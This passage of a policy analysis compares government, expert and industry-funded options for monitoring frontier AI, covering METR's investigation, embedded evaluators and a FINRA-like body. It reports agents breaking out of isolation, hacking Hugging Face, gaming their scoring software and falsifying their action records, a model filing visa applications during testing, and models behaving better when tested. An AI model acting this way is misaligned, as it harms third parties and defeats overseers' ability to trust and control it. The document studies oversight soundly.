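| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal staffing | Critical infrastructure |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Law enforcement and responsibility |
| David Sacks | Venture capitalist and co-chair of the president's science advisers | Risk study |

CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* lists most of these tasks. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members. With them and the defence secretary as members, the group has enough authority to settle disputes between departments, which a unit inside NIST cannot do. None of the four leaders made a career of testing AI models, so the group depends on others for technical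 judgement.

The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), that period began on 15 October, when members adopted the charter at their first official meeting. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. At the meeting, members also commissioned the risk study from the president's science advisers. The study will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability".

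The charter leaves most of the responsibility with the companies. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that risk would still be managed mainly through industry. The task force would look for ways to improve the federal response under existing powers. In an interview reported by The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton*, Bessent similarly put the responsibility on "the people at the labs" and called some AI leaders' warnings alarmist.

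The task force has started on one of the six monitoring functions, collecting information. Michael is to develop a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the task force's first case, in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested. The leaders then warned the industry that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate corrections.

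It is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored that warning. Clayton told CNBC that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, but no federal law on frontier AI makes late notification an offence. The members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter proposes examining whether companies should have a legal duty to report incidents. Such a duty would be a real addition, but only Congress could make it general and lasting.

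The task force has also been following up on the companies' own promises. On 3 December members met six signatories of the Accord, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports the dates they agreed. The companies are to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. By 31 January they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have independent board committees review their compliance. Senior officials can evidently get competitors to meet and agree to a timetable, which a charity would find difficult. But the companies will choose the auditors and run the controls, while the officials check whether the companies have met the dates.

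So far the Super Intelligence Force is a coordinating committee with a plan for collecting incident reports. It has not announced a programme for testing models or a staff of investigators. Democratic Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it had no durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, also a Democrat, questioned whether it would offer more than public relations. The charter allows an extension beyond 120 days or a transfer of the group's functions to an agency. CAISI would be an obvious candidate for some of those functions if it had the staff.

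The Justice Department has a separate task force with a similar name. A memorandum of 13 October set it up, and the department announced it on 5 November. According to National Law Review, it has six tasks:

- organise the department's criminal and civil enforcement on AI;
- prevent its offices from getting in the way of each other's investigations;
- recommend enforcement priorities;
- act as the main contact for the Super Intelligence Force;
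- take over the work of an earlier AI task force and coordinate civil lawsuits brought by the department;
- write guidance on prosecutions and companies' compliance, and advise on legislation.

None of these involves testing a model, and prosecutors usually act only after the damage is done. The memorandum also names foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudulent companies as targets, and gives its purpose as protecting American leadership in AI. That description fits a hacker who steals a developer's model better than it fits a careless developer.

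The department's lawyers may have to notify the task force before they open an AI investigation or seek charges. National Law Review points out that such a requirement tends to slow investigations and gives companies' lawyers another set of officials to approach. The requirement could also stop two offices from making conflicting demands of the same company.

### What a president can undo

The main objection to government leadership is that a president or minister can redirect or close an executive body at will. In January 2025, Trump ended the Biden-era requirement that companies report safety tests. Three days later he signed another order, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *FEDERAL · 15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, to revoke other AI policies that he considered barriers to American innovation. The testing unit at NIST, whose staff could have read the companies' reports, kept going with a new name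 and new priorities.

Supporters of government leadership can reply that this is how elections are meant to work. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and voters elected the candidate who ran on it. A monitor whose direction no election could change would be harder to defend as democratic.

This reply holds for policy decisions but not for the handling of evidence. A new president may decide to accept more risk from AI, and voters can later reject that choice. But if officials hide or change test results, voters no longer know what risk the president has accepted for them. CAISI's missing reports are therefore a more serious problem for government leadership than the repeal of Biden's order, even if a staff shortage turns out to be the reason they are missing.

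The objection also applies to other kinds of monitor. Donors can end a charity's work, and a company can withdraw its models, without any debate in a legislature. Governments also differ in how reliable they are. Britain's institute and CAISI both started in November 2023 without statutes of their own, and both went through changes of governing party and name, but the British institute kept a much larger budget. This fits Hanretty and Koop's finding that a country's political habits affect a regulator's independence more than formal rules do.

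A statute might not fully protect an American monitor either. Under a 1914 law, a president may remove an FTC commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without claiming any of these, saying her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court had upheld the 1914 protection in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), and in *Trump v. Slaughter* Trump's lawyers asked it to overrule that decision. In September 2025 the court let him keep Slaughter out of office while it considered the case, with three justices dissenting, and it heard arguments that December.

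Under Trump's reading of the Constitution, Congress could create and fund an AI agency and set its duties by law, but it could not stop a president from dismissing the agency's leaders. Under Slaughter's reading, Congress could give them fixed terms and require a good reason for removal. The case makes little difference to the interim bodies, because CAISI's director and the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force have no comparable protection from removal. It matters to anyone who accepts political control now because they expect a statute to end it later. Ferguson heads a commission that Congress designed to be independent while serving as vice chair of a White House task force, which shows how far political control can already reach.

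A future agency's powers may affect how well Congress can protect it from the president. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court read *Humphrey's Executor* as covering expert commissions that do not wield substantial executive power. An agency that can block a release, as Amodei wants, has such power. One that only tests models and publishes the results, as OpenAI wants CAISI to do, has a better claim to protection on that reasoning. Congress might therefore find it easier to protect the testers if it gives the power to block a release to someone else.

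A statute can also protect CAISI's work even if the president can still replace its director. Congress could require CAISI to publish its results by a fixed date, which would also bind a new director, and give it money that the Commerce Department may not spend on anything else. In June, the House science committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Making CAISI permanent would give its staff more security, but their ability to publish unwelcome results would depend on the duties Congress wrote into the law.

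## Leadership by technical experts

People who want technical experts to lead frontier AI monitoring argue that judging frontier models takes rare skill, that experts can start sooner than a ministry can hire, that experts don't face elections, and that other countries will accept their findings more readily than a foreign government's. They can also point to August 2026, when the non-profit METR published a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while members of Congress were asking why the US government's CAISI had stopped publishing reports on AI systems.

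### Skill and judgement

Evaluators have to get a model to show what it can do and notice when its test results are misleading. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants outside evaluators who can spot misleading results, because a model may only pretend to share its developer's aims. An official without technical training would struggle with either task.

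Governments can hire people with technical training, as Britain did, but AI companies have hired far more of them. O'Brien, Chan and colleagues set out nine criteria for deciding whether governments, their contractors, grant-funded outsiders or companies should develop AI tests. They treat the skill required and a company's conflict of interest in assessing its own models as separate difficulties. The people who know most about a model usually work for its developer, so the best argument for outside experts is that they have enough skill and fewer conflicts of interest.

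Experts also disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for research that underlies today's models. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and LeCun has dismissed such fears. Whoever chooses the experts for a monitoring body can therefore influence what it concludes.

Such disagreements matter less for a single test, because two researchers who disagree about extinction risk can still agree on whether a model broke into a computer. But good test results do not prove a model is safe. AISI, the British institute, considers the science too young for outside evaluations to certify safety, although it thinks the evaluations give companies a reason to work harder on safety.

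Someone also has to decide how much risk is too much, and technical skill gives evaluators no special right to do so. They can avoid the decision by measuring against a limit set by someone else, but without a statute, the company often sets that limit. For example, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators check, as part of their job, whether a developer keeps its own safety commitments.

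### Speed, politics and borders

METR's investigators arrived at OpenAI's offices 16 days after the end of the attack. A new government office could hardly have begun hiring in that time. Private inspectors have also started work before there was a law in other industries. Tech Policy Press describes how the first TÜV, one of Germany's technical inspection organisations, began as an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers.

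METR needs an AI company's permission to evaluate its models. After Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to give outside evaluators access, Anthropic took about five weeks to announce its first team and OpenAI took about nine. Britain's taskforce recruited a strong research staff in roughly four months, then waited longer than that for some companies to hand over a model. An expert body therefore has a fairly short head start over a government one, and once both have staff, both must wait for the same companies to grant access.

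Experts outside government are safer from political pressure, since a president cannot dismiss METR's director or tell its staff what to test. But voters cannot replace evaluators whom they consider too timid or too friendly with the industry. Many evaluators chose the work because they fear an AI catastrophe, so they may lean towards caution. That leaning would matter a great deal if the experts could block a release, but it matters less if they only publish findings, because officials and voters can still decide to accept the risk.

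A government's national loyalties can make people abroad less likely to trust its findings. When CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models were much easier to misuse than American ones, Chinese readers had reason to doubt it. A charity that tested both countries' models in the same way might persuade more of them. But the best-known evaluators are American or British and negotiate mostly with American companies, so the Chinese government may not see them as neutral either.

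Governments also share their methods. AISI (2026) describes a meeting in Seoul where an international network of government bodies compared evaluation tools and discussed problems in testing agents. The network has completed its first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators, which suggests that government bodies and independent experts can use the same methods.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

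OpenAI invited METR to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three investigators as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits.

| Date in 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|
| 29–31 July | First visit, which the two sides had expected to be the only one |
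| 5–6 August | OpenAI invites the investigators back after they question how it put the data together |
| 15–16 August | OpenAI supplies a fuller set of records after their second report notes gaps |
| 26 August | METR publishes its findings |

OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. Later visits helped them correct mistakes. For example, they had thought a recurring label in the messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it referred to an agent.

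About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible to complete, so they cooperated on ways to fool the software that scored them. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found that agents had done so on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated.

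According to The Decoder, OpenAI had reported that the agents broke in to steal the solutions to a cybersecurity test. METR concluded instead that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scoring worked. If METR is right, a developer that only hid its answers better would not remove the agents' incentive to break in.

The investigation was narrow. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators had seven questions to answer. They did not examine earlier incidents in training, a later breach of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI had investigated the attack, or its plans to prevent another. A small share of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and the records were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they called "often-unreliable".

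OpenAI also had considerable control over what METR published. METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in METR's private report. METR also changed some of the draft's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. METR could tell readers whether the redactions had removed anything important, and it stated that they had not, except where noted in the report.

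METR therefore judged the evidence, while OpenAI decided on access, the period under review and part of what the public could read. The inquiry was still much better than what the public would have had otherwise, and no American official published anything comparable, but it dealt with only one attack. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI may contest that number in court, but if even a quarter of those incidents fit the description, experts who investigate only when invited will miss most of them.

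The Decoder reported that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to investigate the causes of the most serious ones, ideally by giving the job to independent researchers.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late and too little:

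- A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and some of the worst failures could happen then.
- The danger depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model, for example on whether its monitoring software covers every place where agents run.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. Apollo stood to benefit from this, because it hoped to become such an evaluator. But the Hugging Face attack supports its argument, because testing a finished product could not have caught agents that misbehaved during development.

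Amodei made embedded evaluators the first step of the plan he published on 12 September. They would have continuing, "employee-like" access, report incidents and help assess how a company trains its models. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for competitors, and asked governments to require it of other developers. Sam Altman replied, "We will do the same," according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

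Negotiations were harder than the promises suggested. Reuters reported in October that both companies, fearing for their trade secrets, had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish. Those secrets can include information essential for judging a model's risks. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* quotes a source saying that the company had recently become more open in the talks. The publicity may have helped METR, although the source gave no reason for the change.

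By the end of November the two companies had announced the following arrangements:

| Company | Evaluator | Task and access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Six people with office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture | Early-stage partnership on model evaluations and adversarial testing |
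| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them |
| OpenAI | METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Search for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of a model's alignment after training |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analysis of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

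Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, which includes SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and much broader access.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Its main weakness is that bank supervisors work for a government regulator with legal powers, while METR has only the rights Anthropic agreed to give it. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and said they would spend most of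 their time keeping up with internal documents. He offered no data, but six people can read only a fraction of what a large AI company produces, so the choice of what to read will matter a great deal.

### What the evaluators asked for and what they got

In September, more than 100 AI experts and evaluators, including Hinton, signed an open letter that set out minimum conditions for embedded evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, which coordinated the letter, wants evaluators to have meaningful independence, full editorial control, protection from retaliation and the same access as senior employees, according to Human Resources Director's *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says* (2026). It also wants them to refuse any payment that depends on their findings.

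The table compares these conditions with the most generous arrangement at Anthropic and Apollo's arrangement at OpenAI. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays TechCrunch's reporting, describes most of Apollo's terms.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Full editorial control | Anthropic cannot veto findings, but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly | Apollo publishes its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence that Apollo prints in support |
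| No payment tied to findings | Anthropic requires that evaluators own no stake in it and do not depend on it financially | OpenAI's protocols deal with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods |
| Protection from retaliation | METR may criticise redactions, but Anthropic chose METR and no American law obliges it to keep METR | OpenAI's protocols include dispute resolution, but the pilot ends after four months |
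| Access equal to senior employees | Close to that of the risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may meet |

Neither arrangement meets all the conditions, though METR's comes much closer. The most damaging restriction at OpenAI may be the one on contact with employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious complaint is likely to want to speak to Apollo without OpenAI's involvement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal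 Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees.

OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also promised Apollo not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will find that promise hard to check, because OpenAI may still withhold material on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty.

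Apollo obtained the right to explain the limits of its work, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the agreement. METR and Redwood had less freedom in a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave the company a 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. The terms have therefore improved since the summer, even at the stricter of the two companies.

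*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise of "employee-like access". It notes that the company linked the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning the promise. A voluntary promise is easy to reinterpret in this way because nobody has the authority to rule on what its terms mean.

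The letter's signatories themselves describe embedded evaluation as a complement to other outside oversight. They may be right not to claim more, since even an evaluator who met every condition could report a dangerous training run but not stop it.

### A standards board instead of a White House agency

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026) that an American AI agency would fail even if Congress created one. He says that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. On his reading, waiting for a statute would not solve the problem of political control.

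He would build on what the companies already do. They publish safety frameworks and reports on each model, and some have elaborate internal reviews. Microsoft has reviewed more than 1,900 cases of sensitive uses since 2019, and after one review it refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. In his view, no one independent checks that the companies follow their own procedures. He wants an independent board to write a standard for frontier developers, and auditors to verify that each developer meets it.

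His model is the setting of international accounting standards. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write the standards, and for about 25 years it operated somewhat like a private club. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) then refused to recognise its standards unless it changed. In 2001 the standard-setting board became independent of the industry that funded it. Its members gave up their jobs at firms and took salaries from a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of public regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

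The design divides the control rights sensibly. Experts write the rules, a foundation pays them, and officials can keep an unsuitable person off the board but cannot rewrite a standard. But the experts also depended on governments. The committee became independent because the SEC would not accept its work otherwise, and companies follow accounting standards because securities laws require them to. An AI standards board set up today would have no regulator insisting on its independence and no law enforcing its standards. It could publish a standard within months, but each developer could decide whether to follow it.

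Accountants also know better than AI evaluators what they are measuring. They disagree about how to value assets but express the value in money, whereas evaluators have no agreed unit for a model's tendency to deceive. AISI doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe. An early AI standard could more easily cover procedures, such as how much time outsiders must have for testing or how quickly a company must report an escape. Such a standard would help show whether a company had been careful, but the public might take "audited" to mean more than that.

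### The Oversight Board's experience

Meta launched its Oversight Board in 2019, after several crises over posts on its platforms. The board judges Meta's decisions partly by international human rights law, which Meta cannot rewrite. Yoshino and Lemos, two of its members, think that AI companies also need a standard they cannot rewrite, or at least one they have committed to in advance and cannot change for convenience. They object that Anthropic's published "constitution" for its Claude models has no means of enforcement.

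Human rights law would help an AI monitor less than it helps the board. The board can compare a deleted post with decades of rulings and scholarship on when a government may restrict speech. Human rights law also protects life and privacy, but it does not specify how often an agent may escape from a test. An AI monitor would need more specific limits, and somebody with authority would have to choose them.

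Yoshino and Lemos also want overseers to come from different regions and cultures, because people all over the world are affected. Groups of technical experts are seldom that diverse. METR chose its six people at Anthropic for their ability to assess AI risk, and they do not represent, for example, a hospital in Brazil that an AI agent might attack. A separate panel could represent the public when a company sets its risk limits, while the evaluators handle the measurements. The company would have to agree to listen to the panel.

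Yoshino and Lemos's proposal includes a "duty to act", which would address one weakness of expert bodies. An independent evaluator that depends on a company for access may prefer to avoid conflict with it. If the evaluator's charter requires an inquiry after every serious incident, its director can tell the company that the inquiry is mandatory. Yoshino and Lemos also consider laws necessary, but they expect laws to lag behind the technology, so they would keep such bodies even after a good statute had passed.

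### How much the experts depend on the companies

METR's policy is not to take payment from a company for assessing it. This is stricter than the Evaluator Forum's rule, which would allow a fee that did not depend on the findings. In an experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully when factories no longer chose and paid them, which suggests that such rules matter. But METR's policy allows free use of a company's models. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 worth in the Hugging Face investigation, and it had unusually high usage limits that allowed it to work quickly. A donor might have covered this cost, but only OpenAI could provide the records.

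METR was unusually frank in acknowledging that this dependence influenced its judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report, although it stands by its conclusions. It relies on good working relationships with companies, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators after the next serious incident. This influence did not require a threat from OpenAI. Carpenter and Moss would not call it capture without evidence that the company intended it, but the report may still have been milder as a result.

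Some evaluators also work with the companies in other roles. METR relied on non-public evidence when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and it disclosed that it had received some of this evidence through other collaborations with the company. Apollo did joint research with OpenAI on deceptive behaviour before becoming an assessor there. Such work makes evaluators better at their job by teaching them how a company's systems function, but it may also leave them assessing methods they helped develop.

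Technical experts can also have commercial ties to a rival of the company they monitor. Anthropic, for example, is one of the outside investors in the start-up Goodfire. OpenAI therefore has some reason to limit what Goodfire sees, and readers would have some reason to be cautious if Goodfire criticised OpenAI.

People also move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. Former employees know where to look for problems, but an evaluator who hopes for a much better-paid job at a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to competitors. Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly for this reason, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. Cooling-off periods between jobs reduce both problems, but they shrink the pool of candidates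 in a field where, by the experts' own argument, skill is rare.

Donor funding, fixed contracts and publication rights can weaken the companies' influence over evaluators, but a company can still decline to renew the arrangement. A law could change that, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists embedded evaluators among five elements that AI safety legislation should contain. Until Congress passes such a law, an expert body is in the strongest position when several competing companies have agreed to admit it, because a company that expelled it would stand out.

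### The International AI Safety Report

Experts can also lead with a mandate from governments. After the Bletchley summit in November 2023, governments commissioned an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD nominated members of the report's advisory panel. Britain's institute provided the secretariat. The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

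Governments chose the subject of the International AI Safety Report and nominated its advisers, but the experts who wrote it had the final say over its content. The report assesses evidence on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, and it makes no policy recommendations. This keeps the experts out of decisions about how much risk to accept and lets them present disagreements openly. The first edition reported that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, while others consider it likely.

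The report is good evidence that experts from rival countries can agree on a description of the risks. It is much less useful for monitoring, because the experts review research that others have produced, most of it public. They do not test unreleased models, inspect logs or interview a company's employees, so they could summarise METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but could not have carried it out.

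The report also dates quickly. After the writers finished the first edition but before it was published, OpenAI announced striking test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them. In October 2025 the writers began to publish shorter updates between editions. Faster publication would not give them the companies' private records, which the governments behind the report could get only with the companies' consent or through a law.

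## An industry-funded standards body under federal supervision

A body that the AI companies joined and funded could require access to their private records as a condition of membership. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, proposed such a body on 14 July 2026 and wanted the US government to supervise it.

### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, took FINRA, the private regulator of US brokers, as his model. Such a self-regulatory organisation sets and enforces rules for the industry that pays for it, under a public agency's supervision. His plan has five steps:

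1. The United States sets up the body and oversees it. Most of the money comes from the AI industry, because good scientists and large-scale testing are expensive.
2. The body chooses benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and a threshold. Any model above the threshold counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its parameters are public. Models below it are exempt.
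3. Developers voluntarily share frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, for deception, and for attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
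5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The essay says only that the board "includes" independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, so company executives could still hold most of the seats. Hassabis was more specific in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, describing a board with an independent majority, including Turing Award winners, alongside members from industry, government and the open-source community. Whether experts or companies would lead the body depends on that majority and on who appoints it, but he did not specify who would.

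The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that handed over its model two days before release would still be taking part. METR's investigators needed three visits over almost three weeks to understand a single incident at OpenAI. A short review can run existing tests on a model, but it leaves little time to investigate a strange result.

The companies would also help write the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to develop its own held-out tests later, whose questions developers never see and so cannot train a model to answer. He suggests updating the tests perhaps every quarter and dropping those that have become too easy.

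He gives no date for making the reviews compulsory and does not say who would decide whether the tests were good enough. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary system but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards. The essay would also allow a slowdown "if deemed necessary" without saying who would decide. The companies would need antitrust protection before they could safely agree to a slowdown.

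The essay appeared one day after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The reviews it proposes cover models that are on sale or about to be, so they would not cover an agent that escapes during training. At a summit in Dublin in October, Hassabis called the summer's incidents "early warning shots". He wanted the industry to bring in containment experts from biology and nuclear power, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026).

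### The Treasury-backed version

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's reprint, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The new regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does.

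Under this version, Wall Street firms would set safety standards jointly with the AI companies. Banks are obvious targets for hackers, which gives them good reason to want strict tests of models' hacking ability. They might therefore balance the developers better than a few professors could. Banks have less reason to care about biological weapons or about agents that deceive their developers. Bloomberg's sources left open how the regulator would raise its money, which tests it would run and what authority the SEC would have over companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares were not publicly traded.

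At first the idea had unusually wide support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised Hassabis's essay, Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Even David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a regular opponent of regulation, thought it better than direct government control, according to Kahn. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that Washington should regulate the companies but preferred a federal agency.

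The support did not last. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a September Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, reports that Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia each spoke to Trump against an industry-funded regulator. They worried about who would sit on it and that it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not agree to set up the regulator. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft executive order had circulated inside the administration.

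Musk and Zuckerberg run competitors of those three companies, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Their worry still deserves an answer, because at step 4 Hassabis's body could stop a competitor's model from reaching American customers, which an ordinary AI monitor cannot do. A board dominated by the three largest contributors could set a test that their own models pass easily.

Vice President JD Vance told reporters that companies "begging the government to regulate them" seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse".

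OpenAI then announced on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that the companies had first wanted federal oversight and now planned to create the organisation themselves. Without a public supervisor, it would resemble FINRA mainly in being funded by its industry.

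Hassabis told Axios he hoped his standards body would be working "before year-end". By October he was saying that some sort of international standards body would eventually be needed, according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*. Bessent also shifted his emphasis, calling on the industry to police itself, The Straits Times reported. The administration has since focused on the Accord, under which each company hires its own auditor, so a federally supervised body is very unlikely to open in 2026.

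### How FINRA works

FINRA dates from 2007, when the brokers' national association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. It operates under a 1938 law that allowed associations of brokers to regulate their members under SEC supervision. Today almost any brokerage that deals with the public has to belong to FINRA. Its more than 3,000 member firms pay fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading.

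FINRA's rules require its board to have more public governors than industry governors. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, put the balance at about 11 to 10 in *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a podcast from Lawfare. The board normally sends a draft of any new rule to the SEC, which publishes the draft for comment and approves it if it is consistent with the securities laws. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

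Suppose FINRA's staff accuse a broker of putting a retired client's savings into unsuitable investments. They can demand the broker's records, and refusing to provide them is itself an offence. A panel, usually made up of a FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, hears the case and can impose a fine, a suspension or a ban. The broker can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

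| Control right | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint and remove | The board fills the public seats, member firms elect some industry governors, and the SEC can remove officers | An independent majority, with nobody named to choose it |
| Pay | Member firms, through compulsory fees | Mostly AI companies |
| Set the agenda | FINRA, under SEC supervision | The body, with help from the companies at first |
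| Obtain access | Members must hand over records | Voluntary at first, later a condition of US release |
| Judge the evidence | FINRA's staff and panels, subject to appeal | The body, with federal agencies on national security |
| Publish | Disciplinary decisions and a public database of brokers | Companies publish technical summaries of their models; no rule covers the body's own findings |
| Act | Fines, suspensions and expulsion, subject to SEC review | Advice at first, later a veto on US release |

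A disciplinary case against a broker can take years, but a frontier model may be out of date within months. An AI standards body would need a much faster appeals process, or a company could win its case after the model had lost most of its value.

### FINRA's record

In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7 per cent had a record of misconduct, and roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. An adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 per cent of that group found work in the industry within a year.

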